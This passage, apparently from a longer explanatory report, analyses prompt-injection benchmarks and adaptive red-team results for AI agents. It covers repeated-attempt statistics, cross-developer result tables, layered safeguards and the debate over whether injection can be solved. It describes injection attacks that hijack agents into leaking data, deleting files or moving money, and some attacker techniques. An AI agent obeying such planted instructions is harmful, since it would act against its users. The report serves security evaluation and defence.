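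In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, because a large collection can be one attack repeated thousands of times. In the same research, a defence let through less than 0.5% of ready-made attacks, but attackers succeeded on up to 10% of 40 hard tasks after about 250 rewrites.

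An adaptive test lets the attacker see what happened and try again. Anthropic uses Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human insight. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade first practised on earlier models in 40 scenarios, then made 200 attempts per scenario against the new models. Anthropic says this favours the attacker, since real attackers don't know the exact deployment and risk being detected each time they fail. But anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and practise on their own account, so the victim may receive only the finished attack.

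### What repeated attempts reveal

In late 2025, Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with what The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong" attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

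p = 0.047, k = 10:    1 − 0.953^10  = 0.38
p = 0.047, k = 100:   1 − 0.953^100 = 0.99
```

The measured rates were lower, especially for long series of attempts.

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap means that attempts do not all have the same, independent chance of success. Some combinations of task and attack succeed quickly, while others fail however often the attacker tries. The figures are close to what we would see if attacks had a 7.5% chance of succeeding at each attempt in 63% of cases and never succeeded in the other 37%. The expected success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100. Real cases surely don't divide so neatly into two groups, and later attempts may also add little because they resemble earlier ones.

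Anthropic's Shade results for Claude Opus 5 show the same clustering. In the computer-use test, where the model controls a screen, keyboard and mouse, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. All of these successes, about 15, came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

A low average can therefore hide one job that the assistant can't do safely. Successful attacks are more spread out in the coding results, where a similar average of 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but across 13 of 40 scenarios. Probes on the tool results cut this to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. The average over all 40 would still mislead a company that runs one of those four jobs every day.

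The clustering means that, at least with the methods tested, even an attacker with unlimited patience won't always succeed. But a low single-attempt rate shouldn't reassure a defender, because attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about one time in 20 on a single attempt and nearly two times in three with repeated attempts.

### Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. Its first large competition for AI agents, in spring 2025, drew nearly 2,000 participants, who made 1.8 million attacks and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to The Decoder. A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection and required attackers to hide the hijacking from the user. Gray Swan's paper *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded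 against each model.

The success rate reported for attacks in these competitions depends on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) distinguishes an attempt, in which a participant tries an attack and sees the response, from a submission, in which the participant asks for a verdict. People naturally submit the attempts that seem to have worked, so the rate per submission would be much higher than the rate per attempt. The organisers also gave the models false names, different for each participant, to stop people from picking a favourite target.

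Gray Swan then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attackers aimed at irreversible harm such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the attacks people found and kept 1,130 that worked well across several models. Anthropic published these results in July 2026 in the Opus 5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model.

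| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Single attack attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is too large to dismiss, and the test conditions mostly favoured Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

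The attacks, however, came from a contest against other models. They had worked against Opus 5's competitors or predecessors, but nobody in the contest could revise them against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic had planned a live bug bounty for that purpose but was still setting it up when it published the card. The fall from Opus 4.5's 33.6% within 10 attempts to Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 also doesn't reliably measure progress, because the two tests used different attacks.

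Gray Swan has held more of these contests in April, June, July and August 2026. The AI company Reflection reports in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty on working agent products. Attackers have to get past a product's filters and permission checks as well as its model, so the results should better reflect the risks users face.

### Anthropic's browser results, layer by layer

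Anthropic published its own browser evaluation in August 2026, when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying users. Without added safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks supplied by professional testers worked on Opus 4.5 and 3.8% on Opus 5. With probes on incoming content and the classifier that checks outgoing actions, none worked on Opus 5 and 0.3% worked on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

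The Opus 5 system card describes a similar test in more detail, with ten attempts in each of 129 simulated environments. These are the results with extended thinking on. Auto mode here means the probes and the action classifier together.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
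| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Without the outer layers, Mythos 5 did nearly as badly as Opus 4.8, although it was among the best on Gray Swan's benchmark. The outer layers made up the whole difference, so a weak model with good safeguards did as well here as a strong one. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, but the browser results give only their combined effect, which isn't enough to tell which layer stopped which attacks or how often both would miss the same one.

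Anthropic designed, ran and graded this test of a product it sells. It replaced the grading model it had used in November 2025 and added manual review of the attacks marked as successful. The review removes false successes but would not find real ones that the grader had missed.

The August figures also count only the attacks that reached the model. Sometimes Claude took a different route through a website and never saw the planted text. Excluding those runs is stricter, because including them would lower the attack success rate even though no defence had worked. However, it means that the models faced somewhat different sets of attacks, and Opus 4.5 encountered fewer than the others.

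### What zero successes can establish

No successes in 129 scenarios does not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate were p, and the scenarios were independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n of them would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 129:   p = 0.023
```

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3%. The single break against Opus 4.8 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3.6%, so the test can't reliably distinguish the two models when auto mode is on.

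Treating all 1,290 of Anthropic's attempts as independent would lower the limit to about 0.23%. The clustering in the Shade results is a reason not to do so, because ten failed attempts in a scenario where no attempt ever succeeds are hardly more informative than one.

The calculation also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what users will meet, but they include only what Anthropic's testers thought of in 2026. Johann Rehberger's August attack on Claude Code's auto mode exploited a weakness that stopping other attacks, however many, would not have revealed.

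### What the developers publish

Developers differ widely in how much they report. VentureBeat compared four of them in June 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published newer figures.

| Developer | Documents | Injection tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark, and adaptive tests of coding, computer use and browsing, with and without safeguards |
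| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 system card, April 2026, and GPT-6 Sol figures, October 2026 | For GPT-5.5, an internal test of connectors with known attacks. For GPT-6 Sol, one score for direct and one for indirect injection |
| Google | Gemini 3 model cards and safety framework report, as of June 2026 | None |
| Meta | Documentation for its open Llama models, as of June 2026 | AgentDojo |

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The resulting 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%. Anthropic's figure is the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, using attacks selected because they had fooled several models, while OpenAI's is a score on its own test. Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% isn't comparable either, because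 the attacks are still different.

Meta's AgentDojo results belong in a third category because they use public attacks that current models may have seen in training. Anthropic's browser figure of zero is for a product with all its safeguards on, so it isn't comparable to another developer's figure for a bare model. Even within Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the other models, because contestants developed the attacks by targeting that model directly.

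Most disclosures omit results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, and says OpenAI's system card had no equivalent measure. The test shows that a single figure can greatly understate how often attacks succeed, but its results don't carry over to hostile emails, because jailbreaks come from the user.

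A developer that publishes little can still have secure models. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own test results, in which two Google models resisted injection best. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models did almost as well, while attacks on Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time.

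A single outside tester makes comparison much easier. But the December figures shouldn't be compared with July's, because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also sells testing tools to the companies it ranks, so it is not completely independent.

### Whether the problem can be solved

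After the Opus 5 release, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew an optimistic conclusion from the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Boris Cherny of Anthropic made the smaller claim that the model is "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The company is more careful. In November 2025 it described even a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk, and in its August post it called prompt injection a moving target.

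OpenAI took the opposite view in December 2025, when it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the fullest argument for that position the same month, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research.

SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely ended it by keeping commands and data separate, but David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way. Training the model or marking the text can make the model favour some parts of the text, but neither creates a boundary between commands and data. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and advises against using them where the remaining risk is intolerable.

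This argument is about guarantees, so a low attack success rate doesn't refute it. A model with no internal boundary can still resist nearly every attack that people write, as Opus 5 seems to. The argument also covers only the model, so it doesn't rule out a boundary in the surrounding software, as in CaMeL. David C himself recommends this kind of design.

The disagreement is therefore about whether attackers will keep finding new methods faster than developers train models against them, as they have so far. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on July 20 that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, with Claude for Chrome among the targets. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claimed successful attacks on leading models from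 every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but a claim that an attack works is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, because one reproducible attack is enough.

David C's practical advice applies whoever wins that race. He suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack. He also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the tools its user would let a stranger use.
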